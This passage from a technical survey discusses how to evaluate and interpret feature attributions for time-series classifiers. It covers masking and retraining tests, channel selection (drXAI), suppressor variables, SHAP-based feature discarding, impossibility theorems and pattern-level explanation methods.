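TIMING, the attribution method introduced with CPD, changes the path that integrated gradients follows. It keeps random segments of the recording at their real values while scaling the rest down to zero, and averages over different choices of segments. The gradients then reflect what happens when part of a temporal pattern disappears, and the intermediate inputs stay closer to real recordings. However, the attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

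TIMING's lead also depends on the replacement values. In a larger test on the mortality data, its CPD was 0.597 against 0.549 for integrated gradients when zeros replaced the masked values. With averages, the scores were 0.250 and 0.243, and GradientSHAP matched TIMING. The lead was much larger on sensor data from boilers, where the scores were 1.578 and 0.752 with zeros, and 1.259 and 0.759 with averages.

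On artificial data, methods with a higher CPD were not necessarily better at finding the informative values. On one dataset, ContraLSP, which learns a mask, scored 0.85 for recovering these values and had a CPD of 0.158, while TIMING scored 0.43 and had a CPD of 0.208. Jang and colleagues point out that a network need not rely on the values that determined the label, so both results could be correct.

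### Classes that hardly respond

A masking score averaged over a dataset can also hide a class for which the test does not work. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five attribution methods on four datasets and two network designs. They masked up to half of each recording twice, once starting with the most important values and once with the least important. Their degradation score averages the gap between the two resulting probabilities over the $m$ masking steps:

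$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{least first}} - q_i^{\text{most first}}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after step $i$. A score above zero means that masking the values ranked as important does more damage. On the FordB dataset, the scores for one class clustered around zero with every kind of replacement, while the other class's scores varied widely and were often high.

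This probably happens because the network has learned to associate the replacement values with one of the classes. A sleep detector, for example, may classify a flat signal as quiet sleep. Flattening the important channels then lowers the score during an arousal but reinforces the prediction during quiet sleep, so even perfect attributions would fail the test on quiet periods.

The average degradation score then depends on the class proportions in the test set. If the score is 0.4 for arousals and 0 for quiet periods, the average is 0.2 on a balanced test set but 0.02 on one with 5% arousals.

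Baer and colleagues propose a penalty for such differences. With two classes, they subtract half the absolute difference between the class scores from the overall average. If the classes are equally large, the result is the lower of the two scores. On the FordA dataset, ablation with zeros gave an average score of 0.205 for one network, which the penalty reduced to −0.001. That implies scores of about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. The replacement strategies with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes.

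The penalty reveals the gap but not its cause, since attributions could really be worse for one class. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), the same group therefore built eight artificial datasets with the distinguishing pattern in a known location. In each, the pattern was either stronger or longer in class 1 than in class 0. The attributions matched the known locations better for class 1 in seven datasets, but class 0 scored better on the masking test in six. For individual examples, the average correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

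The known locations are also an imperfect standard. A network can recognise a sudden rise in level from its edges alone, and correct attributions would then miss most of the marked stretch. Both studies by Baer and colleagues mask time points in single-channel recordings, but a replacement value that resembles one class would cause the same problem when masking whole channels. Results from channel tests should therefore be given separately for each class. Using several replacement values that push the prediction towards different classes would also help.

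### Retraining on eight of fifty channels

Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs because the new model is trained only on the channels that remain. Serramazza and colleagues tried this on the full military press data, whose 50 channels record the horizontal and vertical positions of 25 body parts. They averaged the signed attributions over time and examples, kept the eight highest-scoring channels and retrained five classifiers. They compared these channels with the eight that experts recommend and the 14 chosen by ECP, a method that selects channels whose class averages are far apart.

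| Accuracy | Attribution (8) | Experts (8) | ECP (14) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dResNet | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.573 | 0.504 |
| ResNet | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| ConvTran | 0.828 | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.831 |
| MiniRocket | 0.810 | 0.769 | 0.791 | 0.805 |
| ROCKET | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.836 | 0.823 |

ConvTran, the transformer whose attributions produced the ranking, performed almost as well when retrained on only the 8 top-ranked channels out of 50, so the ranking passed the retraining test for that network. Retraining on the experts' channels worked about as well, although the two sets overlapped little. Many small sets of channels evidently hold enough information, so the result doesn't show which channels the original transformer relied on.

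The two ResNets improved greatly, but they train poorly on many channels, so removing channels may help them even if the ranking is mediocre. The comparison did not include retraining on eight random channels, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the ranking. The accuracies are also optimistic because they are the best of five training runs.

### drXAI on synthetic and real recordings

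The same researchers then developed channel selection into a method called drXAI, which they describe in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*. It has four steps:

1. Train Hydra, a fast classifier that uses random filters, as ROCKET does.
2. Explain its predictions for up to 50 training examples per class, using ablation or sampled Shapley values.
3. Rank the channels twice, by the absolute value of the mean and by the mean of absolute values.
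4. Cut each ranking at its "elbow", where the scores level off, and keep the channels that survive both cuts.

The researchers then trained three more demanding classifiers on the selected channels, three times each. These were ConvTran, InceptionTime and MultiRocket-Hydra, an extended version of Hydra.

#### Forty synthetic channels

In the synthetic data, 20 of the 40 channels are informative. Each example contains two fast waves in two randomly chosen informative channels, and the class depends on whether the sum of their frequencies exceeds a threshold. The comparison includes ECP, its close relative ECS, and TSelect, which trains a small classifier on each channel and discards weak or redundant ones.

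| Selection | Informative channels kept | Uninformative channels kept | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| drXAI, ablation, class prototypes | 19 | 0 | 0.735 |
| drXAI, Shapley, class prototypes | 9 | 0 | 0.658 |
| ECP | 12 | 17 | 0.634 |
| drXAI, ablation, zeros | 4 | 0 | 0.586 |
| ECS | 4 | 2 | 0.578 |
| drXAI, Shapley, zeros | 2 | 0 | 0.555 |
| TSelect | 4 | 6 | 0.555 |
| Random | 2 | 5 | 0.536 |

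No drXAI run kept an uninformative channel, while every other selector did. Ablation with zeros kept only four channels, all of them informative, so the elbow may have cut off a good ranking too early. Counting the informative channels among the top 20 would test the ranking independently of the cutoff.

Losing informative channels makes classification much harder here because the label depends on two of them at once. Both waves are visible in 90% of examples with 19 of the 20 channels, in 19% with nine, and in 3% with four.

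A better selection still did not always give higher accuracy after retraining. InceptionTime reached 0.653 with the nine channels from the Shapley run but only 0.527 with the 19 from ablation. In a test that used InceptionTime alone, the nine channels would have ranked higher, although they were the less complete selection. Averaged over the three classifiers, accuracy was only slightly higher with the 19 channels (0.735) than with all 40 (0.725).

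#### Four real datasets

The tests of drXAI also included brain recordings (144 channels), the Arc Loss dataset (96), and body positions during the military press and rowing (50 each). The accuracies below are averages over four datasets and three classifiers.

| Selection | Mean accuracy | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| ECP | 0.697 | 65% |
| drXAI, Shapley, class prototypes | 0.692 | 82% |
| drXAI, ablation, zeros | 0.689 | 89% |
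| ECS | 0.688 | 69% |
| drXAI, Shapley, zeros | 0.666 | 89% |
| All channels | 0.665 | 0% |
| drXAI, ablation, class prototypes | 0.665 | 80% |
| Random | 0.606 | 58% |
| TSelect | 0.519 | 83% |

drXAI's advantage on real data is that it keeps fewer channels. No version was significantly more accurate than ECP, ECS or all channels, though all four beat random selection and TSelect. ECP and ECS use no attributions at all. The version that did best on the synthetic data was the least accurate of the four here, mainly because of the military press data, so success with known channels did not predict success on real ones.

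Accuracy also fell in some cases that the averages don't show. On the brain recordings, drXAI kept between 5 and 13 of the 144 channels, and InceptionTime's accuracy fell from 0.677 to about 0.60. ConvTran's accuracy on the same data rose with three of the four channel selections and stayed level with the other.

ConvTran's largest gain was on the military press data, where its accuracy rose from 0.538 with all channels to between 0.599 and 0.733 with the selected ones. In the 2024 study it reached 0.831 with all 50 channels, but that was the best of five runs under a different training procedure, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that poor training explains the 0.538 at least as much as harmful channels do. Substituting 0.831 would raise the average accuracy with all channels from 0.665 to about 0.690, about the same as the best drXAI versions.

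Random selection is also a weak control because it randomly chose both the channels and how many to keep. It kept 117 channels of the brain recordings and only four of the military press data. Random sets of the same size as drXAI's would show more clearly what the ranking adds.

drXAI ranks the channels with Hydra and then retrains other classifiers. Good accuracy therefore shows that channels useful to Hydra are useful to other models too. It reveals little about how the final ConvTran or InceptionTime model reaches its decisions, since each could rely on the selected channels in a different order. To find that out, an analyst would have to explain the final model and mask its channels.

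#### Selecting time points

drXAI can also select stretches of time in single-channel recordings. In a synthetic series of 20,000 points, of which the first half was informative, the Shapley version with class prototypes kept exactly that half. ConvTran needed too much memory to train on the full series but reached an accuracy of 0.921 on the selected part.

On whale recordings from Cornell, the whole procedure with ablation and class prototypes cut ConvTran's running time from 216 minutes to 13, while accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.865. The procedure doesn't always save time. For city sounds with 44,100 points per recording, computing the Shapley values took about 150 minutes, while MultiRocket-Hydra could train on the full data in 32 minutes.

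### Weather and radio link failures

Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, used a ranking to simplify both the model and its inputs. Their framework, Prometheus, explains neural networks that predict whether a radio link in a mobile phone network will fail within the next day. The inputs are four days of link measurements and weather data, plus static facts about each site. The data come from the operator Turkcell and cover a rural and an urban area.

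Papry and colleagues computed SHAP values only for correctly predicted failures, summed the signed values over time and averaged the sums over events. In a transformer-based network, the number of seconds the link was unavailable and a count of background bit errors together accounted for about 86% of the importance. Weather and static inputs scored close to zero, and the researchers removed them along with the parts of the network that processed them.

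They also applied feature attribution to an LSTM. The same two indicators ranked highest, but temperature, precipitation and humidity had more weight, so they kept weather series in the reduced LSTM and dropped the static inputs.

| Model | Inputs | Parameters | F1, rural | F1, urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Link, weather, static | 13,400 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Reduced transformer | Link | 5,800 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
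| Original LSTM | Link, weather, static | 154,700 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reduced LSTM | Link, weather | 11,000 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Papry and colleagues attribute the LSTM's use of weather to its limited ability to handle many series at once. But the LSTM receives weather as summary statistics, such as means and extremes, while the transformer receives measurements from the three nearest stations, merged by a graph network. The different weights they give to weather could come from this encoding as well as from the architecture.

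Retraining the transformer without weather raised precision from 0.58 to 0.73 in the urban area and left it about the same in the rural one. This settles one doubt about the ranking, which pools only correct detections and so could miss an input that prevents false alarms. If weather had prevented them, removing it should have lowered precision.

Papry and colleagues also ran masking tests on the reduced transformer. With only the two leading indicators present, it kept 96% of its F1 score in the rural area and 67% in the urban one, so the other link indicators still matter in the urban area. Masking both leading indicators reduced F1 to zero, which confirms that the network relies on them. But F1 is a coarse measure for rare events, and failures make up only 0.3% of the rural examples and 0.06% of the urban ones. F1 is zero whenever no real failure scores above the threshold, even if the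 scores still carry some information.

#### The ranking or the smaller network

The higher F1 shows that the transformer can do without weather and static inputs, but the improvement may not be due entirely to the ranking. The reduced network also has 57% fewer parameters and no graph network, and a smaller model may overfit less when failures are so rare. The gain is larger in the urban area, where failures are rarest, which fits this explanation.

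So does the LSTM. Its reduced version still uses weather data but has 93% fewer parameters, and its F1 also rose, although by less than the spread between the five data splits. Papry and colleagues chose the inputs using importances computed on the test data of each split, then compared the models on the same data, which could favour the reduced versions slightly. drXAI avoids this by explaining only training examples.

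Two more models would help separate the effect of removing the weather and static inputs from the effect of using a smaller architecture. The first would be the original transformer with constant values in place of those inputs. If its F1 rose to 0.83 in the urban area, removing the inputs would be enough to explain the gain. The second would be a transformer of about 5,800 parameters that still receives every input. If its F1 reached 0.83, the smaller architecture would explain the gain, and the weather data would not have been lowering the F1.

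## What a high or low rank does not establish

People often conclude more from a channel ranking than the scores establish. An engineer may drop the lowest-ranked channels, and a doctor may take the highest-ranked ones as signs of the event or even as its causes. Either can be a mistake even if every attribution is exact.

### Zero attribution on all real data

A score of zero does not establish that a channel is safe to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct models that depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every input that can occur. They do this with a linear program that holds the SHAP values at zero on the real data while making the output vary as much as possible with the feature.

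A smaller example can be worked out by hand. Suppose channels $a$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, but exactly one of them is non-zero at any time. The four possible inputs $(a,b)$ are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely. The model is

$$f(a,b) = a\,(1 - 4b^2)$$

On these inputs, $b$ is zero whenever $a$ is not, so the output always equals $a$. Yet $a$ has a SHAP value of zero every time. Take the input (1, 0), and fill in missing channels with values from other examples:

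- If $a$ is added first, $b$ is still unknown. It is 0 half the time, which gives an output of 1, and ±1 half the time, which gives −3. The expected output falls from 0 to −1.
- If $a$ is added second, $b = 0$ is already known, and the output rises from 0 to 1.

The average of −1 and +1 is zero, so all the attribution goes to $b$. The mean absolute SHAP values over the four inputs are 0 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. The outputs of −3 cause this, and they come from inputs that never occur, such as (1, 1).

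#### Shuffling the columns

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing SHAP values. Each row then mixes values from different examples, so the explained inputs include ones such as (1, 1), where $a$ has a SHAP value of −2. Over the shuffled data, each channel has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5.

The theorem behind this covers every combination of values that the features can take individually, whether or not those values occur together. A feature's SHAP value is zero for all these combinations if and only if the model's output does not depend on the feature across them. The proof writes the SHAP value as the difference between two averages of expected outputs, one with the feature known and one with it unknown. The second average cannot depend on the feature, so if the difference is always zero, the first cannot either. Bhattacharjee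 and colleagues then show that this averaging can be undone without introducing any dependence on the feature, so the model's output cannot depend on it.

A second theorem covers small scores. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

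$$E\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon$$

This guarantee is weak when there are many features. A constant guess of 0.5 already has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 40 features the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00016. Also, the expectation is over shuffled data, so the error on real recordings could be larger.

The results apply to interventional SHAP, the version of SHAP that fills in missing values independently of the known ones. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. Neither the results nor this bound covers DeepLIFT, which produced the rankings for the sleep-arousal detector.

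In a time series, if each time point is a feature, shuffling the columns combines neighbouring values from different recordings and destroys every waveform. An analyst could instead shuffle whole channels between recordings. The guarantee should still hold, because the proof does not appear to require that a feature be a single number. But a channel could then score high only because the shuffling creates unrealistic recordings.

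Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features. Retraining without a channel is a more direct way to check whether the network needs it, as in the radio-link study, where the network did not need weather data.

### Copies and redundant channels

A channel can also rank low because it shares credit with a copy. Suppose channels $a$ and $b$ always carry the same signal, channel $c$ carries another, and the model computes

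$$0.5a + 0.5b + 0.6c$$

Suppose a linear model gives channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and $a$ and $b$ are copies of the same signal. If all three channels equal 1 and the baseline is zero, $c$ ranks first with an attribution of 0.6, although the signal shared by $a$ and $b$ contributes 1.0 in total. With weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, the model gives the same output whenever the copies agree, but $a$ ranks first and $b$ last. The order of the channels therefore depends on how training happened to divide the weight between the copies.

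A channel can also receive credit even though other channels make it redundant. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the target is $X_3$ plus noise. $X_1$ and the noise terms each have variance 1. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two variables add nothing to a prediction of the target. The table shows how much more of the target's variance each variable explains, depending on which variables are already known.

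| Already known | Added by $X_1$ | Added by $X_2$ | Added by $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only $X_1$ | – | 1 | 2 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0 | – | 1 |
| Only $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | – |
| Both other variables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zheng and Raskutti propose using the minimum instead of the average, which correctly marks $X_1$ and $X_2$ as redundant. But the minimum shows only whether one channel can be removed while all the others stay. Two exact copies would both score zero, and removing both would lose their signal.

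### Channels with no information about the event

A channel can rank high even if it contains no information about the event. Suppose channel A records a signal of the event plus unrelated noise, channel B records only that noise, and the model computes A − B. Statisticians call B a suppressor variable because it helps the model remove noise from another input.

With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, A is 4 and B is 3. The attributions with a zero baseline are +4 and −3, and the output is 1. A positive-only sum leaves out B, so the user sees +4 for A without the −3 that offsets most of it. If the noise is −3 instead, the output is still 1, but the attributions are −2 and +3. The positive-only sum then leaves out A and includes only B, the channel without any information.

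| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Noise of −3 | −2 | 3 |
| Signed mean | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Mean positive attribution | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the signed mean separates the channels by the information they carry about the event. For a linear model, it does so whenever the baseline is the average recording, because a suppressor such as B has the same average with and without the event, so its signed mean is zero. However, a signed mean of zero does not show that the model ignores B.

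*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epileptic seizures from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. An explanation of this model may highlight both regions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need age to interpret the reading.

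#### How large the effect can be

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the attributions for a more general case. The signal is +1 or −1, the noise in A and B has standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, and the two noises have a correlation of $c$. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_B}{w_A} = -\,c\,\frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

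If $c = 0.9$, $s_A = 3$ and $s_B = 1$, B's weight is 2.7 times as large as A's, so a ranking by gradients would put B first. Attributions also depend on the size of the signals. With interventional SHAP, the root-mean-square attributions of B and A are in the ratio of $|c|\,s_A$ to $\sqrt{1+s_A^2}$, here 2.7 to 3.2. In this two-channel case, B's root-mean-square attribution can therefore come close to A's but cannot exceed it.

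With three or more channels, a channel that records only noise can rank first. Suppose two EEG leads each record the signal plus the same noise, channel B records only that noise, and the model averages the two leads and subtracts B. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, each lead gets an attribution of +2 and B gets −3, so B has the largest absolute attribution.

Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and permutation tests all assign importance to the suppressor. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

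#### Methods that give suppressors no credit

Some methods avoid this by using the training data. The Pattern method, for example, scores each channel by its covariance with the model's output. In the A − B example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to B, so B scores zero.

But a channel can covary with the output even if the model does not use it. If a model uses only the chest belt, an abdominal belt that moves with it will also have a high covariance with the output, so the Pattern method would credit the abdominal belt too.

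Haufe and colleagues argue that a non-zero attribution should always indicate a statistical association between that feature and the target. This requirement is too strict for some interactions. Suppose an event occurs when two signals have the same sign, and each is positive or negative with equal probability. Neither signal alone is associated with the event, but together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of importance needs further work for such non-linear cases.

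PatternLocal, a method from Gjølbye and colleagues, tries to avoid ranking suppressors highly. It approximates the model near one input with a linear function, then measures how each feature varies with that function's output in similar training examples. In a test where the class depended on the product of two hidden signals, PatternLocal assigned almost no importance to a suppressor that LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all highlighted. The method needs enough training examples near the input, which would be hard to find for an overnight recording with millions of values.

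#### Suppressors in masking tests

Masking B with zero changes the output from 1 to 4, and a model retrained without B would make more errors. Haufe and colleagues therefore object that masking tests make methods that highlight suppressors like B look correct. The tests do correctly show that this model needs B, but it would be wrong to infer from them that B carries information about the event.

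MinShap has the opposite problem with suppressors. It assumes a feature that adds nothing to one set of features still adds nothing when the set grows. B adds nothing alone but helps once A is present, so its minimum contribution is zero and MinShap would mark it redundant. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assuming that the target does not cause any of the features. Sensor data often violate this assumption, because an arousal changes the EEG.

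### Predicting the effect of a change

A positive attribution for pulse does not establish that a slightly faster pulse would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

The theorems apply to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

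Suppose a patient's pulse is 70, the baseline is 60, and the score depends only on pulse. The attribution to pulse is then the score at 70 minus the score at 60, by completeness.

| Model | Score at 60 | Score at 70 | Attribution | Score at 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises steadily | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.58 |
| Score peaks at 65, then falls | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.44 |
| Same as the first model from 68 to 72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.58 |

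The first two models have the same attribution but respond to a faster pulse in opposite ways. The first and third respond identically near 70 but have different attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within an interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval. Second, the possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to do. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both.

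Now consider any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score. Its sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that it recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over all models with that behaviour. They satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

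#### How often it matters

A worst-case theorem does not show how often this problem occurs in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include time series or changes to whole channels.

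The theorems do not rule out every use of attributions. In the pulse example, the attribution equals the amount the score would fall if the pulse returned to its baseline of 60. The same is true of each channel in any model that sums separate functions of its channels. Attributions can therefore be more reliable for estimating the effect of replacing a channel with its baseline than for estimating the effect of a small change.

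### Asking a narrower question

#### Testing the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out how a faster pulse would change the detector's output, an analyst can raise the pulse by two beats a minute in each recording and run the detector again.

Checking every possible small change is much harder. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ times the input, and the analyst wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. A test with $n$ random queries has perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

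$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Five queries give a sensitivity of about 92% when $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that when ten features are changed together, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Even one minute of EEG has thousands of values, so an analyst can test only a few chosen changes, such as a loose sensor or a slower pulse.

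#### Grouping related channels

Grouping solves the problem of copies. In the earlier example, $a$ and $b$ together score 1.0 and rank above $c$. Grouping also helps with suppressors, because A's +4 and B's −3 add up to 1, which is exactly the signal. The group's score does not show which member carries the information, but it no longer includes the noise.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions of a group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can. The analyst still has to choose the groups, and a suppressor may come from a different kind of sensor than the channel it cleans.

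#### Conditional value functions

Filling in missing channels with values that are likely given the known ones avoids impossible inputs, but it changes the meaning of the Shapley values. If a model uses only the chest belt signal and the abdominal belt signal is an exact copy, knowing either one reveals the other, so each gets half the credit even though the model does not use the abdominal belt.

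Suppressors still receive credit. Suppose the noise in the A − B example has a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, and the signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If A is 4 and B is 3, knowing A alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.42, and adding B raises it to 1. Knowing B alone leaves it at 0, and adding A raises it to 1. The Shapley values are 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B, instead of +4 and −3. B's value now reflects how much B helps to interpret A rather than the size of the noise.

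### The model, the data and the cause

The abdominal breathing and pulse channels ranked highest for the sleep-arousal detector across the whole dataset. A reader could take this result as a claim about the detector, the recordings or the sleepers, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector relies on the pulse channel | Masking the channel in the existing detector |
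| The pulse channel contains information about arousals | Its association with arousals, or the accuracy of a model trained on it |
| Changes in pulse cause arousals | An experiment that changes the pulse, or a well-supported causal model |

A detector that reads the whole night can use changes in pulse that follow an arousal. Those changes could be a reliable sign of arousals without causing any, so preventing them might lower the detector's score but leave the patient's sleep just as disturbed. Haufe and colleagues warn against treating such features as targets for intervention, because an intervention can change the model's output without changing the outcome it predicts.

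In the suppressor example, if the noise source becomes stronger, A and B rise together and the output stays the same, but if B's sensor fails, only B changes and the output becomes wrong. A high attribution for B is therefore a good reason to maintain its sensor, but not to look for the event in B's signal.

### From a channel to a pattern

Knowing that the detector relies on pulse does not tell the user which pattern in the pulse signal it responds to. The pattern could be a faster pulse, a slower one, a change in its variability or a brief loss of the signal. A mean absolute score also doesn't show whether the channel raised or lowered the prediction. *φ-Table* therefore uses SHAP only to select features, and describes their effects with a separate statistical model. An attribution map shows when a channel mattered, but the user still has to guess which aspect of the signal was important.

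#### L2GTX

Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, describe a network's behaviour in terms of rises, falls, peaks and troughs. The method has five steps:

1. For each selected recording, it alters random segments to make many similar copies and finds the rises, falls, peaks and troughs in each copy. It groups similar ones into clusters and fits a simple linear model that predicts the network's output from the number in each cluster.
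2. It merges similar clusters from different recordings.
3. It scores each merged cluster by the square root of its summed absolute importance.
4. It selects recordings that together contain the most important clusters.
5. For each class, it reports the typical time of each pattern, with its duration or height.

Two networks classifying coffee beans by light absorption focused on the same part of the spectrum. L2GTX found mainly high peaks there for Robusta beans, while for Arabica it found lower peaks and troughs. An attribution map would have highlighted the region without describing this difference.

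Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on six single-channel datasets with two network designs, and they leave patterns that span several channels to future work. The simple models explained between about 50% and 83% of the variance in the networks' outputs. This score measures how well the simple models fit before L2GTX merges clusters, so it does not test the merged summaries. Mekonnen and colleagues still take it as evidence that the summaries remain faithful, because it hardly changed when L2GTX merged more clusters.

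#### Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, look for patterns across many variables. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from a small number of reusable patterns. Here, each of 1,280 patterns has weights for a few variables and up to four time windows, which Yeo and colleagues call islands. The weights are the same for all patients, while the windows adapt to each patient's data. A window with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ has the shape

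$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The original network stays fixed. After the autoencoder has learned the patterns, a separate selector learns which windows are enough to reproduce each prediction. One pattern might combine blood pressure and a drug that raises it over several hours, whereas a channel ranking would list the two separately.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on five networks that predict outcomes such as death from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using more than 130 variables. They replaced the measurements each method ranked most important with the same patient's nearest other values and measured how much the prediction changed. On four networks, the new method's choices changed the prediction more than any competitor's, with scores of 0.043 to 0.097 against 0.037 to 0.063 for the best competitor. On the fifth, it scored 0.016 against 0.071,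 because that network's internal activity does not keep the variables separate enough.

The variable weights account for most of this performance, since removing them lowered the score by 58% to 75%. Removing the time windows and the grouping of variables by organ system hardly changed the score, although allowing only one window per pattern lowered it. The windows make the patterns easier to read, but the tests give little evidence that the original network organises time in the same way.

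The patterns also need names, which a language model wrote after seeing typical patients for each pattern. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 names average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. A language-model judge preferred written explanations based on the patterns to those based on ordinary attributions, but this preference largely disappeared without the names. A plausible name can therefore make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful to the network.

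An analyst can test whether the detector responds to a proposed pattern by editing that pattern out of the recording. If the proposed pattern is a rise in pulse, the analyst can flatten the rise while keeping the average pulse the same, then compare the drop in the detector's score with the drop caused by an equally large edit elsewhere in the channel.
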